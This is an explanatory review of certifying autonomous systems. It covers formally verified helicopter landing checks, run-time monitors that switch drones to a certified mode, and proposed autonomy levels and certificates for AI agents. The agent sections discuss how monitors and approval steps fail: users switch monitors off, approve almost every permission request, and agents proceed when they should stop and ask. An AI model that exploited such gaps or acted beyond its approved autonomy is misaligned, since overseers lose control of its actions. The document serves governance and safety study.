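Eight checks with two outcomes each have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and only one permits a landing. Officials therefore have something definite to approve, because they know what the machine will not do even though they do not know which site it will choose.

Costello and Xu wrote these requirements in the language of a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, and applied them to 11 hypothetical landing sites. The model accepted the one good site and rejected the other ten, which each had a single fault. They also showed the procedure to four naval commanders authorized to qualify helicopter pilots. All four considered it sufficient if its assumptions held, but they had helped write the requirements, so their approval was not an independent check. Costello and Xu say they have not formally verified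 the specification and name simulation and flight tests as the next steps.

Most of the difficulty is in the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the machine can correctly tell harmless obstructions from dangerous ones, although the Navy wants an experienced pilot for this kind of judgement. For example, the wind from the rotor will blow a tumbleweed away, but a tall bush can tip the helicopter over. The checks on slope, crosswind and power margin are also separate, so a site passes even if all three are at their limits, although each could make the others more dangerous.

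The Navy's pilot qualification also shows a weakness in the comparison with human licences. Pilots practise this kind of landing in 17 training events that total 36 flight hours. Their commanding officer then has to trust their decisions when something unexpected happens. Thirty-six hours can be enough because the officer already knows a great deal about people. A pilot who avoids a fence will also avoid a washing line, so nobody needs to test for it. A machine may lack that common sense, so a test of similar length would show much less. However, a thousand aircraft with identical software can share one test record, while every pilot has to qualify individually.

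### Monitors that return a system to a certified mode

Costello and Xu's helicopter has to detect when it reaches a limit and then do something simpler. Other designs use a separate run-time monitor for this, which switches from the complex software to a certified mode when necessary.

A monitor could greatly reduce the testing needed. To show directly that the drone hits an obstacle in fewer than 1 flight in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 flights without a collision. They could instead show that the complex software endangers the drone in fewer than 1 flight in 100, and that the monitor fails to rescue it in fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases. Each claim takes 299 trials, and multiplying the two limits gives the same 1 in 10,000, with slightly less overall confidence. But the staged emergencies have to resemble real ones. If testers stage them with working cameras while most real emergencies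 start with a camera fault, the monitor may fail far more often than it did in the trials.

The monitor also has to act while the certified mode can still recover. Suppose the drone is flying at 5 metres per second, switching to that mode takes 0.3 seconds, and the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 1.5 metres before braking and another 3.1 metres while braking. For the drone to stop two metres from a tower, the monitor has to act when the drone is still 6.6 metres away. A more cautious setting prevents more collisions but interrupts more flights that would have ended safely, and pilots may look for ways to turn the monitor off.

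Tate and colleagues ask, "Who will guard the guardians?", because a faulty monitor can make a dangerous system look safe. Their example is the Boeing 787's transponder, which broadcasts data about the aircraft. Engineers turned a test for misaligned data packets into a software routine for handling them. They set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took. For the drone, testers should count how often the monitor intervenes, because a flight that ended safely may have depended on it.

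Costello and Xu cite a flight test of a monitoring tool that estimates how close an aircraft is to becoming unstable. Stability is a clearly defined physical quantity, but a monitor for cooperation would have to recognise, for example, that a pilot has misunderstood the mode, which is much harder to define and measure.

A certified mode is also a poor fallback if it immediately needs an alert person, because that person may have stopped paying attention. This can happen when Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking for approval. The inspection drone at least hovers before it hands over, which gives the pilot some time.

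### Autonomy certificates for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates that limit how independently an AI agent may work. Its five levels depend on the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator who shares it at level 2, a consultant who advises the agent on request at level 3, and an approver who deals with obstacles and important actions at level 4. At level 5, the user can only observe and, if necessary, switch the agent off.

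A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To obtain one, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body runs its own tests before it decides. For example, if the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, the agent may need approval in new situations and the certificate must be renewed. Feng and colleagues expect renewal to be quicker after small changes.

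They also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it reaches the threshold.

The result depends heavily on that threshold. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone, 92% with approvals and 97% with advice. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 60%, level 4 if it is 90% and level 3 if it is 95%. The method can also give a reassuringly low level to an agent that performs badly. An agent that fails half of its tasks when working alone would miss a 60% threshold and could be placed at a lower level, even though it never asks for permission. For a certificate that sets a maximum, the outside body should instead test whether the agent ever proceeds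 when it should stop and ask.

A low autonomy level does not guarantee safety either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one click of approval poses a similar risk to one that needs no approval. This is a realistic concern, because Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission requests.

Feng and colleagues report no trial of the certificates or the evaluation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy, so different bodies might certify the same agent at different levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, includes Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy.

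When an agent has several modes, a certificate that states only its maximum level of autonomy leaves out much of what an authority would want to know. If users can either approve each action or let the agent work alone, the certificate has to give the level for working alone. It would not cover what happens when a user who has let the agent work alone for an hour takes back control halfway through a task.
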